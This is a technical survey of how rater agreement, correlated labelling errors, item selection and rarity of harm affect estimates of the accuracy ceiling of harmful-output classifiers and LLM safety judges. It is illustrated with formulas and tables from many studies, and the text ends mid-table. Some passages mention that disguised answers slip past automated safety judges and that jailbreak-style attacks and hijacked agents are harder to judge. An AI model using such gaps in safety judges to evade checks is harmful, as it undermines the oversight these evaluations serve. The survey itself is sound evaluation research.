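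The ceiling is hard to estimate from a few labels per item, because three raters may all agree on an item that a fifth of all raters would label differently. Inoshita used several statistical methods to estimate the lowest possible error rate on a dataset of text labeled for emotion, with about 3.4 raters per item. With seven emotion categories, the estimates ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%. A classifier with an error rate of 38.8% could therefore be far from its limit or already at it.

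### Systems and simulations that beat agreement

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen tried to find the source of the claim that rater agreement caps machine performance. Neither they nor a professional literature search service found any paper that established it, and none of the papers that asserted it cited a source. The service then looked for counterexamples and, among about 100 candidate papers, found six that reported a total of 20 systems with scores above rater agreement. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in real trials. The median agreement was 0.75, and the median system score was 0.836.

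These cases are evidence against a strict limit, but some of the comparisons are imperfect. Most compare a system's F1 score with an agreement figure that may be a kappa, and the two measures match only when chance agreement is close to zero. The search also included only systems that scored above agreement, so it can't show how often this happens. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results are more than noise because scores and agreement rise together, with a correlation of 0.81. But selecting only systems that scored above agreement would produce a positive correlation even if the two were unrelated.

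Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided these problems by simulating the raters and scoring them with the same measures as the classifier. In their first experiment, each item was a random number, and the higher the number, the more likely each of two simulated raters was to label it positive. Each rater labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. They trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, on the combined training labels and repeated the experiment 100 times.

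| Average over 100 runs | Classifier against each rater | Raters against each other |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Kappa | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The classifier scored higher because it learned the raters' general tendency and always chose the more likely label, while the raters were inconsistent. The first step of the ceiling argument is wrong because random mistakes in training labels tend to cancel out, so a classifier can become more consistent than the raters who labeled its training data.

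A kappa of 0.16 is much lower than most projects would accept, so the second experiment made the raters more realistic. Richie and colleagues varied how consistent the raters were and how much their thresholds for a positive label differed. They also let the raters use a second piece of information that the classifier never saw, and in some runs they added random noise to the classifier's answers. The classifier beat rater agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations, including one with a rater kappa of 0.61, slightly different thresholds and some hidden information. A larger gap between the raters' thresholds increased the classifier's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than the raters were to each other.

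In all eight combinations where the classifier fell below agreement, it lacked information that the raters used. In seven of them, its answers were also noisy. In the eighth, the raters were highly consistent, used the same threshold and relied on the hidden information as much as the experiment allowed. A harmful-output classifier could be in this position if it reads only the response while the raters also see the preceding conversation. The raters would then agree based on information the classifier lacks, and better labels would not raise its accuracy to the level of their agreement.

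Richie and colleagues suggest that people kept believing in the ceiling because most older classifiers scored below rater agreement, and because classifiers tend to score higher on tasks where raters agree more. Researchers may have wasted money because of this belief. In 2015, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen collected a new set of word-similarity ratings, partly because models had reached rater agreement on the existing sets, though those sets might still have been useful for improving models.

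### From the score to true accuracy

The accuracy of the reference labels is a better guide to the ceiling than agreement. Let r be the probability that a reference label is right, which developers can estimate from the agreement of three or more raters. Let a be the classifier's true accuracy. On yes-or-no items, the classifier matches the reference label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, its expected score is

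$$s = ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

A perfect classifier has a = 1 and scores r. Solving for a gives the true accuracy behind any score:

$$a = \frac{s + r - 1}{2r - 1}$$

In the first formula, each extra percentage point of true accuracy raises the score by 2r − 1 points, which is 0.94 points when r is 97.2% and 0.6 points when r is 80%. Independent label errors therefore make improvements look smaller, but the score keeps rising until the classifier is perfect.

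Without independence, r and s only narrow true accuracy down to a range. Suppose the labels are 97.2% accurate and a classifier scores 93% against them. Out of 1,000 outputs, 28 have wrong labels, and the classifier differs from the label on 70. The classifier is right when it differs from a wrong label, so its true accuracy depends on how many of the 28 are among the 70.

| Wrong labels that the classifier contradicts | Classifier's own errors | True accuracy |
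|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 42 | 95.8% |
| About 27, as independence predicts | about 44 | 95.6% |
| 14 | 70 | 93.0% |
| None | 98 | 90.2% |

In the best case, all 28 wrong labels are among the 70 mismatches, and the classifier's own errors are the other 42. In the worst case, the classifier is wrong on all 70 mismatches and also repeats the 28 wrong labels. The general range is

$$r + s - 1 \;\le\; a \;\le\; 1 - |r - s|$$

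Assuming independence is generous because it puts this classifier close to the top of its range. Even in the best case, the classifier makes 42 errors of its own, and correcting every label would raise its score by at most 2.8 points.

Santhoshkumar V (2026), in *TamilEOT*, used an estimate of r in this way for a speech task, detecting whether a caller has finished speaking. One person checked 197 clips, and the labels were estimated from these to be about 97.1% accurate. The best classifier scored 86.1%. By the formulas, its true accuracy is 88.4% assuming independence and between 83.2% and 89.0% without that assumption. If the estimate of r is right, the classifier is wrong on at least 11% of clips, which supports Santhoshkumar V's conclusion that label quality was not the main limit on accuracy.

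### Classifiers that learn the raters' mistakes

A classifier's measured accuracy can also exceed the label accuracy r, because the classifier can learn to make the same mistakes as its raters. Suppose the policy allows general safety advice about poisons, but the raters flag every answer that names one. If the same raters label the training data, the classifier can learn to flag those answers too. A classifier that copied all 28 wrong labels in the example and made no other errors would score 100%, although its true accuracy would be 97.2%.

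Once the score is above r, any further increase lowers the classifier's maximum possible true accuracy. If r is 97.2%, a classifier that scores 99% has a true accuracy of at most 98.2%. A score of 97.2% could come from a perfect classifier or from one that is right only 94.4% of the time.

The Tamil speech project could have this problem because one language model labelled both the training and the test clips. El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern in *HUME*, which compares people with 13 text embedding models (models that turn text into numbers for tasks such as search and classification). They warn that "superhuman" scores on tasks with low rater agreement may come from reproducing patterns in the labels.

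### Testing whether a classifier beats the average rater

Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, offer a way to show, without knowing the true labels, that a classifier is more accurate than the average human rater. They calculate an upper bound on the average rater's accuracy and a lower bound on the classifier's. If the classifier's lower bound is higher than the rater's upper bound, the classifier is more accurate.

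The upper bound assumes that when one rater is right about an item, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ are then both right on at least p₁ × p₂ of items, so they must agree at least that often. Averaging over every pair among K raters gives

$$\text{average rater accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} m_{ij}}$$

where m_ij is the agreement between raters i and j. Unlike the consensus model, this bound allows raters to share errors, which raise agreement and only make the bound looser.

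The sum includes each rater's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the bound too loose when there are few raters. Xu and colleagues therefore mostly use a tighter version that leaves these terms out. For two independent raters who are each 90% accurate, the full version gives 95.4% and the tighter one 90.6%. But the tighter version is an approximation and can fail when raters differ a lot in accuracy. For example, a perfect rater and one who is right 60% of the time agree on 60% of items, which gives a bound of 77.5%, below their actual average accuracy of 80%.

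The lower bound is the classifier's score against the consensus label. It holds if, when the consensus is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one. For yes-or-no labels, that means being right on at least half of the items that the consensus gets wrong. In the example with 28 wrong labels, if the classifier contradicts at least 14 of them, its true accuracy is at least its score of 93%.

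Xu and colleagues applied the test to published results on two language benchmarks. In SST-2, a classifier labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In SNLI, it labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither.

| | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 1,821 | 10,000 |
| Raters per item | 3 | 5 |
| Upper bound for the average rater, full version | 96.0% | 90.4% |
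| Upper bound for the average rater, tighter version | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Best classifier's score | 97.1% | 91.9% |
| Confidence that it beats the average rater | 62% | 99.99% |

The best classifier exceeded both versions of the bound on each benchmark, but the evidence is much stronger for SNLI because it has more than five times as many test items. On a version of the film-review task with five grades of sentiment, the best classifier scored 59.1%, well below the tighter bound of 66.0%.

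The upper bound applies to the average accuracy of a rater picked at random. It doesn't limit a classifier, the best rater or a panel. If five independent raters are each right 90% of the time, the tighter bound is 90.6%, but their majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. A classifier that is 92% accurate could pass the test and still make about nine times as many errors as the panel.

The lower bound fails if the classifier copies its labellers' errors. A classifier that repeated all 28 wrong labels in the example would still score 93%, but its true accuracy would be 90.2%. Xu and colleagues checked their assumption on two tasks with known answers, in which ten people judged the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images. When the majority was wrong about the shape, the weaker of two classifiers was right 58% of the time and the stronger one 89%. However, these classifiers had learned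 from computer-generated images, not the annotators' labels, so they could not have picked up the annotators' mistakes. Harmful-output classifiers often learn from human labels, so they could copy such mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels where possible to check the assumptions before relying on either bound.

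## What happens when raters share the same errors

The consensus formulas assume that raters' errors are independent. When raters make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and the formulas treat the extra agreement as evidence that the raters are accurate. The estimated ceiling on the classifier's accuracy is then too high, and a developer may blame the classifier for errors in the labels.

### What conditional independence requires

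Conditional independence means that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. For raters 1 to K, who give an item the labels x₁ to x_K when its true label is t, this can be written as

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_K \mid t) = P(x_1 \mid t)\times\cdots\times P(x_K \mid t)$$

The two-rate model calculates this product separately for harmful and safe items, then adds the results, weighted by how common each type of item is. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) give the same formula for medical tests in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*.

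Suppose two raters each miss 10% of harmful outputs. If they are conditionally independent, they both miss 1% of those outputs. If they both miss 6%, their errors are dependent. Many projects have raters work alone, which stops them from copying each other, but raters who follow the same faulty guideline will still make the same mistakes. High agreement can occur under conditional independence, because accurate raters usually both give the true label.

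How often two raters are wrong together depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this formula to pairs of language models that check the same factual claims. They point out that raters with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent, but on as many as 5% if the better rater is wrong only on items the other also gets wrong. On yes-or-no items, two raters who are both wrong agree, so each extra percentage point of joint error raises their agreement by two points.

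### Where shared errors come from

Raters can share an error because the guideline has a gap. If it doesn't mention fiction, for example, every rater may pass a short story that contains working instructions, although the policy's owners would have flagged it. Alarming vocabulary can lead raters to flag harmless text, as with the raters described earlier who flag every answer that names a poison. Raters may also lack technical knowledge, such as the chemistry needed to recognise the one detail that makes an answer dangerous. More raters with the same background and guideline would repeat these mistakes. The students Romney and colleagues tested shared a false belief about who had played Spartacus, and a larger class would probably have shared it too.

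Models have similar weaknesses. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) warns that a classifier may flag harmless requests if it focuses on harmful-sounding terms without their context. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit content such as violence. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven automated safety judges on Chinese-language answers and found that one kind of disguise lowered the share of unsafe answers that every one of the seven caught.

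Models from different companies also have common origins. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that vendors train on overlapping public text, test against the same suites, and fine-tune common base models or distil from them (train one model on another's outputs). A panel of models also judges against a single specification that none of them wrote.

A shared judging prompt can also cause raters to make the same errors. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of a judging prompt with the same definition of harm and gave them all to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the wording. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was most accurate. The experiment used only one judge, but if other models respond to wording in similar ways, a panel that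 shares a prompt could be too strict or too lenient as a group.

### A worked example

Suppose three raters label 1,000 outputs, half of them harmful. All three mislabel the same 50, 25 of them harmful and 25 safe. Each rater also mislabels 50 of the other 950, independently of the other two, so each is 90% accurate.

Any two raters agree on all 50 shared errors. On each of the other 950 outputs, a rater is right with probability 900/950, or 0.947. Two raters are both right with probability 0.8975 and both wrong with probability 0.0028, so they agree on about 855 of the 950. In total, they agree on about 905 of the 1,000 outputs, or 90.5%. Raters with the same accuracy but independent errors would agree on only 82%.

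With equal raters, the consensus formula gives a competence of √(2 × 0.905 − 1) = 0.90, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95%. The formula in effect counts each rater's 50 independent errors but treats the 50 shared errors as correct answers. The same mistake carries over to the combined labels.

| | Estimated from agreement | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 95.0% | 90.0% |
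| Accuracy of the majority vote | 99.3% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy of unanimous labels | 99.99% | 94.2% |

The majority label is right on 99.2% of the 950 outputs and wrong on all of the other 50, so its overall accuracy is 94.2%. A perfect classifier would therefore score 94.2% against it. An analyst who expected 99.3% would attribute the five-point gap to the classifier. The earlier formula for estimating true accuracy from a score would give 94.9%, or about 51 errors per 1,000 outputs, even though the classifier makes none. If the developer then trained a larger classifier and its score didn't rise, that would look like further evidence that the model was limiting the score.

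### Why the votes may not reveal the problem

In this example, three independent raters with 95% accuracy would produce exactly the same eight vote counts. Adding two more raters who share the 50 errors would hardly help to tell the two cases apart. The five raters would be unanimous on about 775 outputs and split three to two on about 24, compared with 774 and 23 for five independent raters with 95% accuracy. The extra raters would raise the majority's estimated accuracy to 99.9%, but its true accuracy would be 94.9%, and no number of such raters could raise it above 95%.

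Dependence that affects only some of the raters is easier to detect in principle, but the usual checks perform poorly. Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, and fitted the independence model to about 470,000 artificial data sets. Measures of overall fit detected a problem in 65–74% of them. Checks on individual pairs identified the dependent pair in only 10–12% of cases and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 50–65%.

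The model typically overestimated the share of sick patients that the dependent tests caught, with a median error of 9.4 percentage points. It also underestimated how often the independent tests correctly cleared healthy patients. In a labelling project, two raters who make the same mistakes could therefore look more accurate than a colleague who doesn't, and a vote weighted by estimated accuracy would then give those mistakes more influence.

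It can be reasonable to assume that raters' errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compared ways of reading a gene variant, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring dependence generally causes little bias, even when a hidden factor has a moderate effect on both tests. But it also found that dependence is largest when a yes-or-no factor has a very strong effect on both. A gap in a labelling guideline can be such a factor, because an output either falls into the gap or doesn't, and when it does, every rater may make the same mistake.

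### When the classifier learned from the same raters

The bias reverses if the classifier has learned its raters' mistakes. A classifier that has learned all 50 shared errors and makes no others has a true accuracy of 95% but scores 99.2% against the majority label. The analyst, who still puts the ceiling at 99.3%, would conclude that the classifier is almost perfect and that only better labels could raise its score.

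This classifier would also score five points higher than a perfect one. If the developer corrected the training labels and the classifier learned to apply the policy properly, its score would fall to 94.2%, so the developer might well undo the correction.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured both biases on exam questions with known answers. They used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key, and scored other models against it. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because they lost a point each time they were right and the judge was wrong. Less accurate models scored too high, especially when they came from the judge's provider, because wrong answers that matched the judge's counted as correct.

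### Nine judges and two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of models. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of the 100 people who labelled that pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

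The study converted this correlation into an effective number of votes, with a formula from survey statistics. If k votes have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, their mean has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The mean of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Nine models with an average correlation ρ of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation brings the total closer to 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 votes. In the worked example, the correlation between raters' errors is 0.47, so the three raters are worth 1.5 effective votes.

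To find out what independent voting would have achieved, the study estimated how often each model confused each pair of labels, separately for easy, medium and hard items. It then simulated votes in which the models made errors at those rates but independently of one another.

| | Independent votes (simulated) | Actual votes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 94.0% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy when all nine agree | 99.99% | 90.9% |
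| Items on which all nine are wrong | fewer than 1 | 51 |

The majority vote therefore fell 22 points short of the accuracy expected from independent voting, and it barely beat the best single model, which scored 71.8%. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them. Differences in item difficulty, which can also make errors coincide, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in this simulation.

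Dawid-Skene's accuracy on these votes was 70.7%, slightly below the plain majority's. It can reinforce shared errors. When most models give the same wrong label, the expectation step assigns that label a high probability. The maximisation step then raises the estimated accuracy of the models that gave it and lowers that of any dissenting model. On three other datasets, Dawid-Skene did about as well as the majority or slightly better, closing at most 10.5% of the gap. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy, which requires reference labels, raised the score on the original dataset only to 72.2%.

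### The figure for human raters

The study also reports an effective number of votes for people, which is 5.79 on this dataset, compared with 2.18 for the models. On two other language-inference datasets, the figures are 4.78 and 4.03 for people, compared with 2.35 and 2.48 for the models. The study suggests that the lack of independence is specific to models, but its method can't establish this.

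For each item, the study drew ten labels at random from the 100 that people had given and compared them with the majority of the same 100. The ten simulated raters have no individual habits that carry over from one item to the next, so their errors can be correlated only because some items attract more dissent than others. Any mistake that most people make becomes the majority label and is counted as correct. If a gap in the guidelines misled 90 of 100 people, those people would look more accurate, and the calculation would not show their shared error.

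Using the human majority as the answer key also affects the figures for models. If most people misjudge an item and all nine models get it right, the calculation counts it as an error shared by all nine. Some of the measured correlation may therefore come from mistakes in the human labels.

### Measurements closer to harmful content

Language inference is a different task from judging harm, so the correlations may differ too. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, come closest to measuring them on safety labels. They had 32 models judge whether 1,000 public comments were toxic and compared the answers with the majority of at least 50 human ratings per comment. The 32 models amounted to 1.68 effective votes. By the formula above, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.58, higher than in the nine-model study.

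Li and colleagues studied public comments rather than AI outputs, and judging toxicity takes less technical knowledge than judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. They also drew equal numbers of comments from five bands, ranging from comments that few people called toxic to comments that nearly everyone did, so borderline cases may be more common in their sample than in ordinary traffic. No comparable measurement appears to exist for harmful AI outputs, whether the raters are models or people.

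The result also depends on how "effective" is defined. When Li and colleagues measured how well the panel reproduced the full spread of human opinion on each comment, the 32 models were equivalent to about 1.5 randomly drawn human labels. When they measured how varied the models' departures from human opinion were, the figure was 2.8. Voting can still help when the count is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt labelled product data and amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge.

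### Why mixing models helps only a little

There is only weak evidence that choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. Across 349 models in another collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Replacing weak judges with stronger ones may therefore make the panel less diverse.

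These percentages don't carry over directly to safe-or-unsafe labels. When only one wrong label is possible, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same item. Gorbett and colleagues measured this for 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of these joint mistakes. The rest came from the models' individual error rates, so adding a model whose errors are less correlated may not help if it is also less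 accurate.

*RoPoLL* (2026), a method for combining model judges, gives correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 as typical and attributes them to overlapping training data. Different types of judge can also share weaknesses. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a decision model made 84 confident errors, and the combined verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

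Knowing how strongly raters' errors are correlated makes it possible to predict the effect on a vote quite well. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), predictions that assumed independent errors missed the accuracy of panels of repeated votes from one model by a median of about 8 points on one dataset and 9 on another. After a correction for correlated errors, the median miss was below one point on both. But measuring the correlation requires knowing which votes were wrong, and this can't be determined from agreement alone.

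The average correlation between pairs also doesn't show how often the whole panel is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that a vote can be right on at most 1 − β of items, where β is the share on which every member is wrong, and that pairwise correlations can't determine β. With the same individual accuracies and agreement rates, the three raters in the worked example could all be wrong together on anywhere from 0.5% to 5.3% of items, and their majority vote could be right on anywhere from 85.3% to 94.7%.

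Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems with known answers. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the share predicted from their pairwise correlations. A vote among all 67 therefore could not have been more than 94.8% accurate, a limit that could be found only by checking the models' answers against the answer key.

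## How the choice of items changes the estimate

Some outputs are harder to judge than others, so raters can err on the same outputs even when they share no misconception. A rater's competence is an average over the outputs in the pool, so it falls as the share of hard outputs rises. A ceiling on the classifier's accuracy calculated from that competence may therefore be badly wrong for the same task on other outputs.

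### Easy and hard items in one pool

Suppose raters are right on 98% of easy items and 70% of hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group. In a pool with equal numbers of both, each rater is right on 84% of items. Two raters agree on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08% of the easy items and 0.70² + 0.30² = 58% of the hard ones, or 77.04% overall. From this agreement rate, the consensus formula gives a competence of √(2 × 0.7704 − 1) = 0.735 and an accuracy of 86.8%, nearly three points too high.

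The formula overestimates because errors pile up on the hard items. Each rater is wrong on 16% of the pool, so two raters with fully independent errors would both be wrong on 2.6% of it. These two are both wrong on 4.5%. Their competence D is 0.96 on easy items and 0.40 on hard ones, and agreement depends on the average of D², so for equal raters the formula returns

$$D_{\text{est}} = \sqrt{\overline{D^2}} = \sqrt{\overline{D}^{\,2} + \operatorname{Var}(D)}$$

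where the bar means an average over items. The more the items vary in difficulty, the larger the overestimate.

| | Pool with 50% hard items | Traffic with 5% hard items |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, true accuracy | 84.0% | 96.6% |
| One rater, estimated from agreement | 86.8% | 97.0% |
| Majority of three, true accuracy | 89.1% | 98.8% |
| Majority of three, estimated from agreement | 95.2% | 99.7% |

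Within the half-and-half pool, the estimated ceiling is too high, especially for the majority vote. A perfect classifier would score 89.1% against the majority label and appear to fall six points below the ceiling. If the developer applies the pool's figures to traffic, the estimated ceiling is too low. A classifier that scored 87% against one rater's labels on traffic would seem to have reached the ceiling, although a perfect one would score 96.6%.

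### How safety pools are built

Most items in a random sample of real traffic are ones that nobody would call harmful, so raters agree on nearly all of the sample. For *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), three people labelled each of 240,000 tweets, drawn at random from a single day, as hateful, offensive or neutral. All three gave the same label to 93.4% of the tweets, and only 0.7% were hateful on average. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, an older hate-speech dataset. The choice of posts may not explain the whole gap, because the HateDay raters also practised until they reached an alpha of 0.7.

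Attack prompts can raise or lower agreement. A failed attack may produce a plain refusal and a successful one may produce plainly harmful instructions, both of which are easy to label, but partial success is harder to judge. For *CourtGuard* (2026), a method for adapting safety classifiers to new policies, three people labelled responses to nine sets of prompts under the MLCommons policy. They were unanimous on every response to Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and to one group of attacks, but on only 64% of responses to another attack, Puzzler. If all three labelled every response, the average pair agreed on 76% of the Puzzler responses, and the consensus formula gives an accuracy of 86% for each rater, compared with 100% for the same raters and policy on Alpaca.

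The estimate also depends on which models wrote the outputs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of automated safety tests for small language models, found that ambiguous labels were concentrated on harder prompts and low-quality answers, and were more common for older models and models without instruction tuning. An accuracy ceiling estimated from weak models' garbled answers could therefore be too low for a classifier that judges a newer model's clearer answers.

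Developers often pick conversations because they are difficult. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judged whether responses in serious mental health situations were desirable, and agreed 71–77% of the time. By the consensus formula, their accuracy would be 82–87%. That range is weak evidence of their accuracy on ordinary messages, which rarely involve such situations. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

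Borderline items should lower agreement, though a small sample may not show it. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, had two experts label 158 representative outputs and 40 borderline ones. The 95% confidence interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.87 on the representative outputs and 0.57 to 0.91 on the borderline ones, so it is unclear whether the experts agreed less on borderline cases.

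Some dataset builders choose items in a way that fixes the level of agreement. ForeSight keeps only responses on which its three judges agree, which makes agreement 100% and the estimated accuracy perfect. But in the half-and-half example, two raters would both be wrong on 5.9% of the items they agreed on. One of the two data sources in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) has a strict and a lenient human label for each item. The paper sampled 150 items on which the two labels matched and 150 on which they differed, so the 50% agreement in the sample doesn't show how often the labels match in the source.

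### Reweighting the pool to match traffic

If a developer knows which items are easy and which are hard, the correction is simple. Applying the consensus formula to each group separately gives accuracies of 98% and 70%. Weighting these by the groups' shares of traffic gives 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%, the true figure. In general, if group g makes up a share w_g of traffic and raters are right on a share a_g of it, then

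$$a_{\text{traffic}} = \sum_g w_g\,a_g$$

The developer has to take the weights from traffic, usually by sorting a random sample of it into the same groups. Each group in the pool must also resemble the same group in traffic and contain items of roughly equal difficulty. Otherwise the original overestimate occurs again within the group.

A developer can group items by topic, prompt source or the verdicts of separate classifiers, but not by the votes used to measure agreement. If the developer groups items by whether two raters agreed, the formula gives perfect accuracy for the items they agreed on and no answer for the rest, where it would require the square root of −1.

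Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) used classifiers in this way for offensive tweets in *Agreeing to Disagree*. They trained five versions of a classifier and ran them on 400,000 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. All five gave the same label to about 92% of tweets, while they split four to one on 5% and three to two on 3%. Leonardelli and colleagues then took equal numbers of tweets from each of these groups and collected five human labels per tweet. They weighted each group's results by its original share to estimate human agreement across all 400,000 tweets.

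| | Selected pool | Reweighted to 400,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Raters unanimous | about 43% | 68.5% |
| Raters split 4–1 | 29% | 19.1% |
| Raters split 3–2 | 28% | 12.4% |
| Average agreement between two raters | about 71% | 85% |
| Accuracy from the consensus formula | about 83% | 92% |

The last two rows follow from the vote counts, since six of the ten pairs of raters agree in a 4–1 split and four in a 3–2 split. Reweighting alone raises the estimated accuracy by about nine points. The result is still rough. The classifiers' agreement correlated only moderately with the raters' (0.51), so each group must have contained both easy and hard tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues also attribute most of the disagreement to real differences in interpretation, which the formula counts as error.

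Reweighting can also group items by type of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate in each harm category by how often that category occurs in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the same failure rate counts for more in a common category than in a rare one.

### When harm is rare

When harmful outputs are very rare, most of the "harmful" labels from even accurate raters can be wrong. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and a rater labels 98% of harmful outputs and 98% of safe ones correctly. In 100,000 outputs, the rater would correctly label 98 as harmful and wrongly label 1,998 safe ones as harmful, so about 95% of the "harmful" labels would be wrong.

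| | Truly harmful | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater says "harmful" | 98 | 1,998 | 2,096 |
| Rater says "safe" | 2 | 97,902 | 97,904 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 98 of the 2,096 "harmful" labels (4.7%) are correct. If the pool had equal numbers of harmful and safe outputs, 98% of the same rater's "harmful" labels would be correct.

Against these labels, a perfect classifier would score 98.0% accuracy, and a program that called everything safe would score 97.9%. The perfect classifier would also appear to miss 95% of the harm, because it would flag only 98 of the 2,096 outputs that the rater flagged. It would appear to raise false alarms on only 2 of the 97,904 outputs that the rater called safe. A developer therefore needs one ceiling for missed harm and another for false alarms, each calculated from the raters' two error rates and the prevalence of harm in the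 pool.

Separate error rates for harmful and safe outputs also show which errors are worth reducing. If the rater never missed a harmful output, the share of "harmful" labels that are correct would rise only from 4.7% to 4.8%. If the rater wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe outputs instead of 2%, that share would rise to about half. A majority vote of three raters with the original error rates would raise it to 46% if their errors were independent. Requiring all three to flag an output would raise it to 99%, but would miss six of the 100 harmful outputs. If the three raters also shared a mistake that made them all flag another 100 safe outputs, about half of the unanimous flags would be wrong.

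Raters' reliability can differ between safe and unsafe outputs. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the authors each checked 76 responses that an automated judge had called safe and 76 that it had called unsafe. They overturned 4 of the 228 "safe" verdicts and 27 of the 228 "unsafe" ones. These are disagreements with the judge, not proven errors, but a single agreement rate would hide the difference between the two groups.

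If the error rates are known, Bayes' theorem predicts the effect of prevalence on precision well. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector on three pools of items. Its precision averaged 95.5% on the two pools where at least 82% of items were positive, but was 18.3% on the third, where 10.5% of items were positive. Bayes' theorem predicted 17.7% for the third pool.

The difficulty of the safe cases also affects measured precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculated one detector's precision with attacks fixed at 2% of cases. Precision was 11.7% when all the safe cases were ordinary, 7.6% when 27% of them were deliberately difficult, and 3.9% when all of them were. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends estimating false alarms from the deployment's own harmless traffic and reporting precision for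 a range of plausible prevalences.

Raters may also change their standards when harm becomes rare, which would make error rates measured on an enriched pool unreliable as estimates for real traffic. People who search for rare targets usually become more reluctant to report one. But experiments have also found the opposite, with participants judging innocuous requests unethical once unethical ones had become rare. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, the direction of the shift can depend on whether people learn after each decision if they were right. Labelling projects can rarely give this feedback because they rarely have true labels. One precaution is to measure raters on batches in which harm is about as rare as in traffic.

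### How selection by agreement changes scores

Leonardelli and colleagues also measured how classifiers' scores change with human agreement. They scored their own classifier on test sets with equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive tweets. They then collected five new labels for each of 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval 2020, a public competition, and rescored 81 of the competing systems.

| Human votes on the tweet | F1, their classifier | Average F1, 81 competition systems |
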